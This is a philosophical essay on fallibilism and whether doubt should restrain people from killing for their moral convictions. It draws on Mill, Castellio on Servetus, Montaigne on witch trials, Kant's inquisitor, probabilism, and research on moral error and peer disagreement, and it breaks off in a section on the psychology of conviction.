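# Acting on strong moral beliefs that might be wrong: fallibility, irreversible harm and killing

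## What does it mean to hold a moral belief firmly and admit it may be wrong?

People act on moral beliefs every day, and almost everyone grants that some of those beliefs may be false. The philosophical view behind that admission is fallibilism, which holds that a person can have good grounds for a belief, and can even know that it is true, although those grounds do not rule out its being false. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce named the view in the nineteenth century, and most philosophers who study knowledge now accept some version of it. In ethics, it raises a practical problem, which is most serious when someone believes it would be right to kill or to do something else that cannot be undone.

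Suppose Marta belongs to an underground group in an occupied country. She is sure that it would be just to kill a police officer who tortures prisoners. Ten years ago she was equally sure that her group was right to shoot a deserter, but she now thinks it was wrong. She changed her mind about whether running away deserves death, though she learned nothing new about the deserter. When asked, she says that of course she might be wrong about the officer too.

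It is not obvious how Marta's admission that she may be wrong should affect what she does. If the mere possibility of error forbade acting, she could not kill the officer, but she could not decide to spare him either, since the belief that she ought to spare him may also be false, and his next prisoners would suffer for the mistake. The same reasoning would rule out every choice anyone could make. But if the possibility of error never made a difference, her admission would be empty, because she would do what she was going to do anyway. So the possibility of error has to matter in some cases and to some degree.

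### What fallibilists hold

Leite's *Fallibilism* explains that the word refers to both an attitude and a thesis. The attitude is being open to having made a mistake and willing to give contrary arguments a fair hearing. Leite thinks a person can have this attitude while reasonably treating a question as settled for the purpose of acting. The thesis is that a person can know some claims are true even though they could have had exactly the same justification if those claims were false. For example, most people know who their president is, though their evidence does not rule out that the president died five minutes ago.

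Fallibilists think that no justification is ever conclusive, not that all beliefs are false, as Stephen Hetherington points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*. Most of them are not sceptics, who deny that anyone has knowledge or justified belief at all. Fallibilism about morality also differs from moral relativism, the view that acts are right or wrong only relative to some person's or culture's outlook. Relativism leaves little room for the outlook itself to be mistaken, whereas fallibilism about morality requires that there be something to get wrong.

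Fallibilism is also compatible with high confidence. Marta can be completely sure of her belief and still have grounds that fall short of proof. Hetherington separates the doubt a person feels from the doubt her evidence leaves open, and gives the example of a brutal tyrant who sincerely reports a clear conscience at the end of his life. Moon gives a milder example in *Certainty*, where Fred can be sure that all vaccines are dangerous without having good evidence for it. Marta's confidence likewise doesn't settle whether the officer may be killed.

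Older writers had a name for confidence that is good enough to act on but short of proof. They called it moral certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) quotes Descartes, for whom it was certainty sufficient to regulate behaviour, about things we never normally doubt though we know that, strictly speaking, they may be false. (Kant asked for more, namely that people be certain an act is not wrong before they do it.)

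Bunkenborg (2025), in *Moral Conviction and Moral Uncertainty*, argues that full certainty can sometimes be justified in a moral matter. People who act heroically often profess to be certain that they are right, and others admire them for it. If fallibility makes such certainty unjustified, heroism seems to require irrationality. She argues that in exceptional circumstances, the value of living up to one's fundamental commitments affects the standard a belief has to meet. This defence is attractive for someone hiding fugitives in an attic but harder to accept for an assassin, who will usually also think that the circumstances are exceptional and the commitment fundamental. It therefore needs a way to tell the two apart that does not rest on how either of them feels.

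Moral principles also cause trouble for the usual definition of fallibilism, which counts a belief as fallible if its justification is compatible with its being false. Many philosophers think that basic moral principles are necessarily true if they are true at all, as 2 + 2 = 4 is. A necessary truth cannot be false, so the definition would count even a lucky guess at one as infallible. Hetherington's remedy is to look at how the person came to the belief. Someone who learned that 2 + 2 = 4 by rote from an unreliable teacher holds it fallibly, because learning that way could just as well have left her with falsehoods. In the crude numerical version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, if a process has produced true beliefs 90% of the time, its next belief has a 90% probability of being true, even if that belief is a necessary truth.

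This version suits moral convictions well. Marta may be unable to imagine how "one may kill a torturer to stop him" could be false, but she can still admit that it might be, because she reached it in much the same way as her view about the deserter.

### "I know it, but I may be wrong"

Fallibilists hold that people can know things on inconclusive grounds. Yet "I know that he is guilty, but I may be wrong" seems to contradict itself. If fallibilists are right, why does nobody talk like this?

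Some fallibilists answer that "I know it, but I may be wrong" can be true but is a bad thing to say, because a person who claims to know something is vouching for it. Leite prefers the philosopher Jason Stanley's answer, that the sentence sounds false because it is false. On his reading, "I may be wrong" means roughly "for all I know, it is false", which contradicts "I know it". A fallibilist has to accept a different sentence, "I know it, but my evidence does not guarantee it", which is not contradictory.

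Worsnip (2015), in *Possibly False Knowledge*, thinks this concedes too much. He notices that "I think I know that it is 6pm, but my clock could be broken" sounds fine. If "it could be false" implied "I do not know it", the sentence would amount to "I think I know it, but I do not know it", which sounds terrible. He thinks "I know it, but it could be false" sounds wrong because flatly asserting "I know it" narrows the possibilities under discussion to those in which it is true, which makes the rest of the sentence false. Saying "I think I know it" does not narrow them. *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023) rejects both this explanation and the appeal to bad manners. It defends the view that "I know it, but it could be false" is contradictory, which is still compatible with knowing things on grounds that do not entail them.

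This dispute matters little here, since "I believe it, but I may be mistaken" is an ordinary thing to say. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, repeats an example from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which a passenger tells the driver that he does not think any cars are coming but might be mistaken. Both parts of the statement are useful to the driver. Marta can speak in the same way about the officer without giving up her belief. She should be more careful with the word "know", because on Stanley's reading a person who says "I know this killing is just" has ruled out, as far as she is concerned, that it is not.

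### Whether a moral belief can be mistaken at all

The passenger is wrong if a car is coming, but it is less clear what would make Marta wrong. Moral realists think there are facts about what is right, and that her belief is wrong if it doesn't match them. The question is harder for expressivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes that are more like desires or disapproval than descriptions of the world. It is not obvious how disapproval could be mistaken.

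Simon Blackburn gives the best-known expressivist reply. He says that we admire certain qualities in a judge of moral questions, such as information, sensitivity, imagination and coherence, and know that we may lack them. On his account, to worry that a moral belief of ours is mistaken is to worry that we would give it up if we improved in those respects. Marta can have that worry, and when she looks back at the deserter she probably should.

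Egan found a gap in Blackburn's account. A belief is stable if the believer would keep it through any change she would count as an improvement. It seems that Marta cannot think "this belief of mine is stable, but it may still be mistaken", because on Blackburn's account a mistaken belief is one that such an improvement would lead her to abandon. She can think it of other people's beliefs, though, because she need not share their idea of an improvement. An expressivist would then have a guarantee against fundamental moral error that she denies to everybody else, which is absurdly smug.

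Ridge answers by distinguishing what would happen from what could happen. I am confident that if I dropped my pen, it would fall. I also allow that it might not, because I have not completely ruled out some very strange situation in which a fairy holds it up. These thoughts are consistent because the first is about situations close to the actual one, while the second is about every situation to which I give any chance at all. In the same way, Marta can be confident that no improvement would change her mind while allowing that some consideration she cannot now imagine could properly change it.

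Egan's side can strengthen the challenge by supposing a belief that no possible improvement could overturn. Ridge accepts that a person could not call such a belief possibly mistaken, but he thinks nobody should think of a substantive moral belief that way. Even his confidence that pleasure is sometimes good as an end falls short of certainty, because able philosophers have argued that nothing is really good, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give their arguments no weight. If that belief does not deserve certainty, presumably no belief about whom it is just to kill does either.

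As Ridge acknowledges, this solution assumes that expressivists can make sense of being more or less confident in a moral claim. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, tries to explain how they can. On his account, "I may be mistaken" simply expresses a lack of certainty, and moral uncertainty consists in how far a person plans to adopt attitudes such as blame and resentment. Whether or not the details work, expressivists have good reason to want a theory of this kind, because people plainly are unsure about moral questions and sometimes find that they were wrong. Marta would still face her problem if there were no moral facts of the kind realists believe in.

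### What the doubt is about, and how much of it there is

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence, and they measure it from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If Marta has a credence of 0.9 that killing the officer would be just, she has a credence of 0.1 that it would not be. If her credences are well judged, about one in ten of the convictions she holds at that strength is false.

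Marta may have the wrong man, which would be a factual mistake, or she may be wrong that killing the torturer is just, which would be a moral mistake. Ridge separates these by considering fundamental moral judgements, which do not depend on any factual assumption. Suppose Marta is 0.95 sure that the officer is the torturer and 0.9 sure that killing him is just if he is, while killing him would plainly be unjust if he isn't. Her credence that the killing would be just should then be 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. That leaves roughly one chance in seven that she would be killing someone unjustly, although she feels quite sure of each point separately.

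A credence is a person's degree of confidence that a claim is true, which is separate from how bad it would be to be mistaken. Beddor takes up the philosopher Michael Smith's point that being moderately confident that an act is very wrong is a different state of mind from being highly confident that it is slightly wrong. Even at the same credence of 0.1, a mistake would be much worse when the act might be murder than when it might be rude.

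Different reasons for doubt deserve different responses. *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025) starts from the point that a claim may be false however strongly experience supports it, even if that is extremely unlikely. Since this is true of every such claim, it gives Marta no particular reason to distrust her belief about the officer more than her belief that he will be at his desk on Monday. But she has approved a killing before and come to think it wrong, and if she also learned that her only witness had a grudge against the officer, she would have a definite reason to lower her credence. The objection that she was wrong last time, in a case much like this one, is evidence about this belief, while the objection that she could be wrong about anything is not.

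Finally, suppose Marta checks everything she can before killing the officer, but he is innocent and a colleague has framed him. Her belief may have been reasonable, but she has still killed an innocent man. "She was wrong" can mean that the act was wrong or that she judged badly, and either can be true without the other. When the doubt is about morality, philosophers disagree about whether what a person ought to do depends on whether the act is in fact wrong or on how well she has judged. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who is in fact morally required to act should do so, even if she thinks the act might be deeply wrong.

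### Mill on acting on opinions that may be false

The classic treatment of the puzzle is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that everyone admits to being fallible, but "few think it necessary to take any precautions against their own fallibility". Most people rely instead on the agreement of their own party, church or class, and are not troubled that the causes which made them Churchmen in London would have made them Buddhists in Peking. The physicist David Deutsch made the same complaint in *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (Nautilus, 2013), writing that people seldom contradict fallibilism in the abstract, but few have ever seriously believed it.

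Mill concluded that nobody may silence an opinion on the ground that it is false, because doing so assumes infallibility. He then considered the objection that governments act on fallible judgement in everything they do. They have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. If people never acted on opinions that may be wrong, they would neglect all their interests and duties. There is no absolute certainty, but there is enough assurance for the purposes of life. On this view, a ruler who bans a harmful doctrine assumes no more than a ruler who does anything else.

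Mill replied that the ruler assumes a great deal more. People may presume an opinion true because everybody has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, but the ruler assumes it true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. He argued that human judgement is worth relying on only because people can correct their mistakes, through experience and discussion of what the experience means, so they are entitled to act on an opinion only while others are free to contradict it. Even Newton's physics would deserve less trust if nobody were allowed to question it. Mill objected to deciding a question for others without letting them hear the other side, not to feeling sure of the answer.

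This partly answers the puzzle about Marta. She may act on fallible beliefs, provided she has exposed them to people who want to prove her wrong. But an underground cell is one of the worst places to do that, because its members mostly agree with one another and have good reasons not to discuss their plans with outsiders.

But Mill was writing about silencing opinion, and his argument does not by itself extend to killing. Some of his examples do involve killing. Mill thought that the Athenians who condemned Socrates honestly believed him guilty, and that the high priest who condemned Jesus was probably as sincere as the respectable people of his own day. He also noted that Saint Paul had been among those who persecuted the first martyrs. These cases are good evidence that decent, sincere people can kill the wrong person, but they do not show that killing always involves the assumption Mill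 objected to. A state with a free press can hang a murderer after a public trial without silencing debate about the penalty, because anyone can still argue that the hanging was wrong. Mill himself later defended the death penalty in Parliament.

Mill's reason for trusting fallible judgement was that people can put their mistakes right, and the hanging removes part of that reason. Later discussion can correct the belief that the man deserved to die, but it cannot give him back his life, and by then it is too late to wait and learn more. Anyone who argues from fallibility to a rule against killing has to add a premise about killing itself. Writers had been looking for such a premise since the sixteenth century, when the dispute was about burning heretics.

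## Why did Castellio, Montaigne and Kant think doubt forbids killing for a belief?

In October 1553, the Protestant city of Geneva burned Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician and theologian who denied the Trinity, the doctrine that God is three persons in one. The Catholic Inquisition in France had already condemned him. John Calvin, Geneva's leading reformer, urged his arrest when he passed through the city and then argued for his execution, the historian Michael Bruening writes in *Why one 16th-century theologian's advice for a bitterly divided nation holds true* (The Conversation).

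Sebastian Castellio attacked the execution from Basel. He had once run Geneva's Latin school, but the city council banished him in 1544 after he quarrelled with the city's ministers. In 1554, he and some friends published a collection of writings against the persecution of heretics, under false names and with a false place of publication. The dedication is signed Martinus Bellius. The nineteenth-century church historian Philip Schaff, in *Calvin and Castellio*, doubted that Castellio wrote it, but later editors attribute it to him.

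### What Castellio thought people could know

Castellio wrote that he had looked carefully into the meaning of "heretic" and found only that "we regard those as heretics with whom we disagree". This proves little by itself, since the people we disagree with may well be wrong. His argument also depends on a claim about which disagreements people can settle.

In *About Heretics*, Castellio argued that people agree more readily about crimes than about religious doctrine. Jews, Turks and Christians all say that brigands and traitors are evil and should be put to death, he wrote, and nobody writes books to prove it. In religion, people agree less as the questions become more specific. All three accept that there is one God, but only Christians call Jesus the Son of God, and Christians quarrel among themselves about baptism, the Lord's Supper and free will. Castellio argued that if those questions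 were as plain as the existence of one God, Christians would agree about them too. A magistrate who kills a man over baptism is therefore acting on an opinion that nobody has made evident to other sincere believers.

The Anabaptist David Joris, who wrote to the Swiss authorities to plead for Servetus, asked how many people would be left on earth if everyone could kill those they considered heretics. Castellio likewise argued that on the persecutors' principles, every sect but one would have to be exterminated. In practice, a rule of killing people who are in error means killing those whom somebody powerful believes to be wrong. Since the sects contradict one another, most people who apply the rule will be wrong about something they kill for. Bishop Wazo of Liège had similarly warned in the eleventh century that persecutors may destroy true Christians because they cannot tell who the heretics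 are.

Castellio returned to the limits of knowledge in *On the Art of Doubting*, which he wrote in 1563, the year he died. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Renaissance Skepticism* places him between Erasmus, who thought people should leave obscure questions to the Catholic Church, and Luther, who thought a true Christian must have inner certainty. Castellio thought people could reach reasonable conclusions through judgement and experience, without relying on the Church or inner certainty. He wrote that nature has given us only our senses and our intellect to judge with. So even someone who says that God has settled a question has to use those fallible instruments to interpret Scripture.

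Castellio did not doubt everything. He thought people could know that there is one God and what the basic rules of conduct are, which Saint Paul had described as a law written in everyone's heart. His case against killing heretics depends on this knowledge, because it contrasts a rule he thought plain, that one should not kill a man who has done nobody any violence, with a matter he thought obscure.

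Castellio also made an argument that does not depend on doubt. A monument in Geneva gives his most famous sentence as "Killing a man is not defending a doctrine; it is killing a man". It comes from *Against Calvin's Booklet*, a dialogue between Calvin and a character called Vaticanus, who stands for Castellio. He wrote it in the summer of 1554, but it was not printed until 1612. He explained that if Servetus had tried to kill Calvin, the magistrate would have been right to defend Calvin by force. But Servetus fought with arguments and writings, so his opponents should have answered him the same way. This would hold even if Calvin's doctrine were certainly true, because burning a man does not show that he was mistaken.

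### The case for burning Servetus

Calvin published his defence early in 1554, and all fifteen of Geneva's ministers signed it. He argued that God had commanded the death of blasphemers in the law of Moses, that the good kings of Israel had obeyed, and that the New Testament gives rulers the sword to use against evildoers. He answered the objection that this was cruel by saying that God requires people to put aside even the love between parents and children when God's honour is at stake.

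His colleague Theodore Beza added that heresy is worse than murder because it destroys the soul. According to Schaff's summary, Beza's book also limited the magistrate's power. Only the church could define heresy, rulers had to ignore their own advantage and the rank of the accused, and they could punish only after a calm and regular examination. These rules guard against haste and favouritism, but they offer no protection if the church's doctrine is false, because the church defines the offence and is also a party to the dispute.

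Few powerful people at the time disagreed with Calvin. Even Jerome Bolsec, a Catholic enemy of Calvin, called Servetus a "monstrous heretic" who deserved to die, according to Schaff's *History of the Christian Church*. Some of Calvin's friends were uneasy. Zurkinden, the state secretary of Bern, wished Calvin had let the council defend its own act, and said almost everyone hated the subject.

Beza's conclusion is hard to resist if his premises are true. A soul lost to a false teacher would be lost for ever, so sparing the teacher would also risk a harm that nobody can undo, and a greater one than his death. Castellio therefore had to attack the premises. If Calvin was wrong about the Trinity, he had killed an innocent man and was himself leading Geneva astray. Calvin's sincerity was no evidence that he was right. Calvin answered that he relied on God's word, not on his own opinion.

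### Montaigne on witch trials

The French essayist Michel de Montaigne, a former judge in Bordeaux, applied the same kind of doubt to a question of fact. In the eleventh essay of the third book of his *Essays* (1588), he discussed people whom courts burned as witches. He wrote that killing people requires clear and luminous evidence, and that roasting a man alive on the strength of conjectures puts "a very high price" on those conjectures.

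When witnesses swore that a man had flown on the wind from east to west in twelve hours, Montaigne found it much more natural to suppose that they were lying or that their minds had wandered. He accepted the Bible's own reports of sorcery as certain, but he thought that applying them to events in a French village took a better mind than ours. He also did not think a confession was always enough, because people had confessed to killing others who were later found alive. A prince once let him question ten or twelve prisoners accused of witchcraft, and he concluded that he would sooner have given them hellebore, a remedy for madness, than hemlock, a poison.

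Montaigne also recalled a trial in Toulouse in which two men each claimed to be the same person and the court sentenced one of them to hang. He thought the sentence very bold. He wanted courts to be able to say they did not understand a case, as the judges of ancient Athens did when they told the parties to come back in a hundred years.

Montaigne did not oppose all executions. He made an exception for poisoners, whom he considered murderers of the worst kind. He argued that the evidence a person needs depends on what he will do with it, so a guess that is good enough for gossip may be far too weak for a death sentence. This argument is more widely useful than Castellio's because it does not require anyone to decide which religious questions are obscure. But Montaigne did not say how clear "luminous" evidence has to be, and his argument has less force against moral convictions. If Marta has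 watched the police officer torture someone, she has very clear evidence of what he did, but she may still be wrong that it is just to kill him.

### Kant's inquisitor

Immanuel Kant set a stricter standard, which covers moral doubts as well as factual ones. In the fourth part of *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793), he imagined an inquisitor, firm in his faith, who condemns to death a good citizen accused of unbelief. Kant asked whether the inquisitor followed a mistaken conscience or had no conscience at all, and argued for the lack of conscience.

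1. Nobody should do anything that risks being wrong. Kant thought this needed no proof, and he quoted the Roman writer Pliny's advice not to do what you have doubts about.
2. A person must therefore be certain that the act he intends is not wrong. He need not know this about every possible act, but for the one he is about to perform, the opinion that it may well be right is not enough.
3. It is certain that taking a man's life because of his religious faith is wrong, unless God has made known in some extraordinary way that he wills it.
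4. The inquisitor believes that God has done so. But he knows of the command only through historical documents, which reached him through other people and which people have interpreted, and any of them may have made a mistake.
5. He therefore cannot be certain that God has made an exception. By condemning the man, he risks doing something extremely wrong, and to take that risk is to act without conscience.

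Kant thought that a person could be mistaken about a command that seemed to come directly from God, as well as about one recorded in old documents. His example was Abraham, who believed that God had ordered him to slaughter his own son. Kant went further in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), writing that Abraham should have told the voice that he was certain he ought not to kill his good son, but was not certain that the voice was God's.

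Kant meant something unusual by conscience, which is why he could say that an inquisitor who sincerely thinks he is doing his duty has none. In his view, reason decides whether an act is right, and it can get this wrong. Conscience checks whether the person has examined the act with care. Di Giulio (2024), in *Between Faith and Judgement*, distinguishes two things that Kant expected of a conscientious person, caution in judging and truthfulness about how sure one is. Kant thought that people can be mistaken about their duty but not about whether they believe they are right. So he asked whether the inquisitor was convinced enough "for daring to destroy a human being on this basis", in the English version that Di Giulio quotes, and did not blame him merely for having a false belief.

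Descartes used "moral certainty" to mean only everyday confidence, such as a person's confidence that Rome is in Italy when he has never been there. Di Giulio argues that Kant meant two things by it. One is faith in God and a future life. The other is the certainty of someone who has judged his own act carefully and honestly and found that it is not wrong. Kant once noted that the courts of the Inquisition lack such conscientiousness.

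Kant's claim that people cannot be wrong about their own conviction is hard to believe. An inquisitor might question himself honestly and report that he has no doubt. Kant would have to say that the inquisitor is deceiving himself, which is possible but would need some evidence. The argument about the heretic does not depend on this claim, because the inquisitor's documents do not justify complete certainty, even if he feels it.

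### Probabilism and the rule of taking the safer course

Kant directed his rule against probabilism, a doctrine of Catholic moral theology about what to do when one is unsure whether an act is allowed. The Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina formulated it in 1577, teaching that a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable.

*Kant's Theory of Conscience* (Kahn, 2015) gives the example of leaving one's umbrella at home when there is a 75% chance of rain. The example shows why the doctrine sounds odd, but it could mislead because, as Di Giulio explains, "probable" in this tradition meant worthy of approval and supported by adequate reasons. Two opposed opinions could therefore both be probable, just as two good doctors can recommend opposite treatments. Later theologians commonly held that an opinion was probable if five or six learned and prudent authors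 had reached it independently.

Probabilists also argued that a law binds people only if the lawgiver has made it sufficiently known. If able people who have studied a question think no law forbids the act, they concluded, then any such law is not sufficiently known and people remain free to act. Other theologians thought this gave people too much freedom or too little, and by the eighteenth century there was a range of rival rules.

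| Rule | When a person may do something that might be forbidden |
|---|---|
| Laxism | When there is even a slight case that it is allowed |
| Probabilism | When there is a solid case that it is allowed, even if the case against is stronger |
| Equiprobabilism | When the two cases are about equally strong |
| Probabiliorism | When the case that it is allowed is stronger |
| Strict tutiorism (the safer course) | Only when it is certain that it is allowed |

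The Catholic Church condemned the rules at both ends of this range. Pope Innocent XI condemned laxist propositions in 1679, after Blaise Pascal had ridiculed the Jesuits for such views in his *Provincial Letters*. Nearly every act has some defender, so laxism would have let people do almost anything with a clear conscience. In 1690, Pope Alexander VIII condemned the claim that one may not follow even the most probable opinion. That claim would have made every doubtful law binding, so people would have had to fulfill duties that perhaps nobody had imposed on them.

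Kant's rule is very close to the one Alexander condemned and has the same problem. Kahn objects that people who followed it would find it very difficult to get anything done, because they can rarely be certain that a belief is true. Some acts are easy to dismiss as wrong, such as shooting a classmate for taking one's usual seat, but in the cases that trouble people, a conscientious person may never become sure. Kahn thinks it is a moralist's illusion that enough reflection always leads to a comfortable answer.

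Most probabilists would not have excused the inquisitor in Kant's example, because they did not let anyone rely on a merely probable opinion when another person's established rights were at stake. They agreed in their textbooks that a hunter must not shoot if he cannot tell whether the shape in the bushes is a deer or a man. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI also condemned the claim that a judge may follow the less probable opinion when deciding a case.

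Their position seems better than Kant's. It lets people act on reasonable opinions in most of life but demands more of them when a mistake would harm someone else. It also begins to supply the premise about killing that Mill's argument lacked, since the hunter has no right to risk a stranger's life, even though he may risk his own supper. Around 1900, a few theologians tried to make this more exact. They held that the more important a law is, and the more likely it is to apply, the greater the benefit a person needs before risking breaking it. Some modern principles of moral caution are similar.

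### When the prohibition is doubtful too

Kant held that nobody may act without being certain that the act is not wrong. He also argued that the duty not to kill a man for his faith is certain, while a report that God has made an exception is not. A person who finds the first principle far too strict can still accept the second argument, because it would be strange to let an uncertain exception override a duty one is sure of.

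The comparison works only if the prohibition on killing is more certain than the justification for breaking it. Calvin would have denied this, because he trusted scripture more than human pity. Kant argued that people know their duties through their own reason, whereas revelation reaches them through other people, who make mistakes. But reason is fallible too, and in 1553 most educated Europeans thought it right to execute obstinate heretics.

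Castellio's test has the same problem. He treated general agreement as the mark of an obvious truth, and by that test the death penalty for heresy looked fairly obvious in his day. He could reply that people agreed only that heretics should die, not on who the heretics were. As an example of an obvious truth, he said that nobody wrote books to prove that brigands should be put to death. But people have since written many books on both sides of that question, and most countries no longer execute anyone.

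Marta's case is harder because she is not certain whether killing the officer is right or wrong, so the comparison doesn't settle what she should do. Kant's general rule forbids the killing because she has doubts about it. But she also has doubts about leaving him free to torture his next prisoner, and if letting him live counts as something she does, the rule forbids that too.

The rule can guide people only when at least one of their options is safe. Kant and Pliny assumed that refraining is always safe. This was plausible for the inquisitor, who would have wronged nobody by letting a peaceful citizen live, although Beza would have disagreed. Gandhi later made a similar assumption when he argued that people who cannot know the absolute truth are not competent to punish. Kahn notes that Kant also held that duties never truly conflict. If so, a person always has a permissible option, but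 she may still be uncertain which one it is.

Kahn suggests that Kant might, on reflection, have settled for the view that an uncertain person should do whatever is more likely to be right. This would remove the paralysis, but also most of the restraint. Marta's credence that the killing would be just was about 0.86, so this view would require her to go ahead. The probabilists' exception for the rights of others would require her to be surer than that, but it doesn't specify how sure, and it helps little when the officer's prisoners have rights too.

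Kant believed that the state must execute murderers. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he wrote that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison. Yet a court usually learns who committed a murder from witnesses and documents, the kind of evidence Kant thought too weak for the inquisitor.

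Kant might have answered that reason itself proves that murderers deserve death, whereas no principle of reason supports killing heretics. But this justifies only the penalty and doesn't show that the prisoner committed the murder. A judge who relies on testimony risks killing an innocent person, which Kant would also have called certainly wrong. Fear of this sin helped lead Christian courts towards the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

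A more promising answer is that the judge has acted conscientiously if he examined the case with great care, even if his verdict turns out to be false. That is a sensible standard for courts, but it requires careful judgement, not certainty that the act is right. An inquisitor who had studied scripture for thirty years could claim to meet it. Kant could then no longer condemn the inquisitor simply because he might be wrong, and would have to show that the inquisitor's evidence is worse than the judge's.

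## How often are strong moral convictions mistaken?

An inquisitor and a judge may feel equally sure about a death sentence, and nobody knows how often people who feel that sure are right. Courts sometimes learn from a new witness or a DNA test that they condemned the wrong person, but no such test can show whether a murderer deserved to die. People can still look for evidence about how reliable their own judgement is, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. Marta's change of mind about the deserter is an example.

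### What past societies got wrong

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that modern Western societies, the United States in particular, are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing on a large scale, for which many members of a society share responsibility. His main examples are slavery and the Holocaust, while a single wrongful execution, though tragic, is too small to count.

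Williams argues partly from history. Nearly every society he can think of oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, fought needless wars, or routinely tortured prisoners. Many of the people responsible seem to have sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of being more civilised than the barbarians because they had abolished human sacrifice, though they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents' generation did not, since they grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

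Williams admits that he is not a historian and that this is largely his impression. His argument is not circular, though it may seem so because he uses present values to decide that the Romans were wrong and then concludes that present values are unreliable. A whole society can be confident and mistaken whether or not present values are right. If they are right, the Romans were badly wrong about slavery while feeling sure of themselves, and if they are wrong, the same is true of people today.

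The induction does not give a rate of error. Williams lists crusaders, inquisitors and conquistadors, but nobody has counted the ordinary convictions those people held that still look correct, such as that parents should feed their children. Most strong moral beliefs may well be true. The list does suggest that beliefs about whom one may kill or enslave have often been wrong.

He also argues from probability rather than history. Suppose a person is 95% confident of each of fifteen separate claims, for example that legal abortion is not a catastrophe, that the number of people in American prisons is not one, and that leaving the world's poor without more help is not one. If the claims are independent, the chance that all fifteen are true is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46%, so at least one is more likely than not to be false.

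The chance of having made none of the fifteen mistakes depends on how they are related. Williams points out that many of them exclude each other. For example, a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen excluded each other, the chance of having made none would fall to 25%. But mistakes can also occur together, because whatever makes someone reason badly about prisons may also make them reason badly about poverty. If making one of the fifteen meant making them all, the chance would be 95%.

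Neither figure gives Marta a special reason to doubt her belief about the officer. A person can be nearly certain that at least one of her beliefs is wrong and still be right to be 95% confident in each of them. The induction from history is harder for her to dismiss, because it concerns beliefs very like hers.

Williams recommends finding moral mistakes faster and keeping policies easy to change. He does not conclude that people should avoid every act that might be wrong, because some issues have no safe option and nobody can guard against a mistake that nobody has thought of. For example, a country may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few. His example of a policy to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the matter.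 Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong.

### When equally able people disagree

Marta can also learn about her reliability from people who disagree with her. The philosopher David Christensen gave the standard example in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out in their heads each person's share of a dinner bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, even the one who did the sum correctly. The friend who got $43 can't argue that the other must be wrong because the answer is $43, since her own sum is in question. She needs an independent reason to think he made the mistake, such as that he had been drinking.

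Sarah McGrath applied a similar idea to ethics in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008). She argued that a belief is not knowledge if other people deny it and the believer has no more reason to suspect a mistake on their side than on her own. Many beliefs about abortion, the death penalty and war seem to be in this position. Moral questions are also harder to settle than restaurant bills because a calculator can't check the answer. People can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but they have to use their own moral views to check someone's moral record.

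Marta, for example, was 0.9 confident that killing the officer is just if he is the torturer. Suppose that both answers seemed equally likely to her before she thought about the question, and that she gets such questions right 90% of the time. She then asks Ana, who is right just as often and reached her view independently, and Ana says that the killing would be unjust.

- If the killing is just, Marta was right and Ana was wrong, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
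- If it is unjust, Marta was wrong and Ana was right, which had a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

These are equal, so Marta's credence should fall to 0.5. If Ana were right only 70% of the time, the two figures would be 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and Marta's credence should fall to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. If Ana were right 90% of the time and agreed with her, Marta's credence should rise to about 0.99. But if Ana were repeating what the leader of Marta's group had taught them both, her agreement would add no evidence. So the approval of ten comrades may be weaker evidence about the killing than the opinion of one outsider.

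Some philosophers think Marta may keep her view. Thomas Kelly argues that what she should believe depends on all her evidence, including the original arguments. If she has judged those arguments correctly and Ana has not, splitting the difference would give Ana's mistake as much weight as Marta's good reasoning. But a person who has reasoned badly will also think she has reasoned well, so even if Kelly is right about what the evidence supports, his view gives Marta little help in finding out whether she has judged it correctly.

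Adam Elga offers a different defence. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, such as whether a fetus is a person, so each side thinks the other is often wrong about such things and does not regard them as equally reliable in the first place. The same is true of many political disputes, but this reasoning makes it very easy to dismiss opponents. If Marta discounts everyone who rejects political killing because she thinks they are wrong about it, no disagreement could ever count against her view.

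Standing firm is easier to justify when the opposing view is absurd. If one friend says that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can be confident that the first has made a mistake. Likewise, someone who sees nothing wrong with torturing children for fun gives people a reason to distrust his moral judgement rather than reconsider their own. The view opposing Marta's is not absurd in this way, because plenty of thoughtful people think that nobody may assassinate even a torturer.

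### What conviction does to judgement

Ana's opinion can help Marta only if Marta takes it seriously, and people with strong moral convictions often do not take other people's opinions seriously. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure moral conviction by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong. They do not decide in advance which issues are moral, so they can classify one person's view on abortion as a moral conviction and another's as only a preference.

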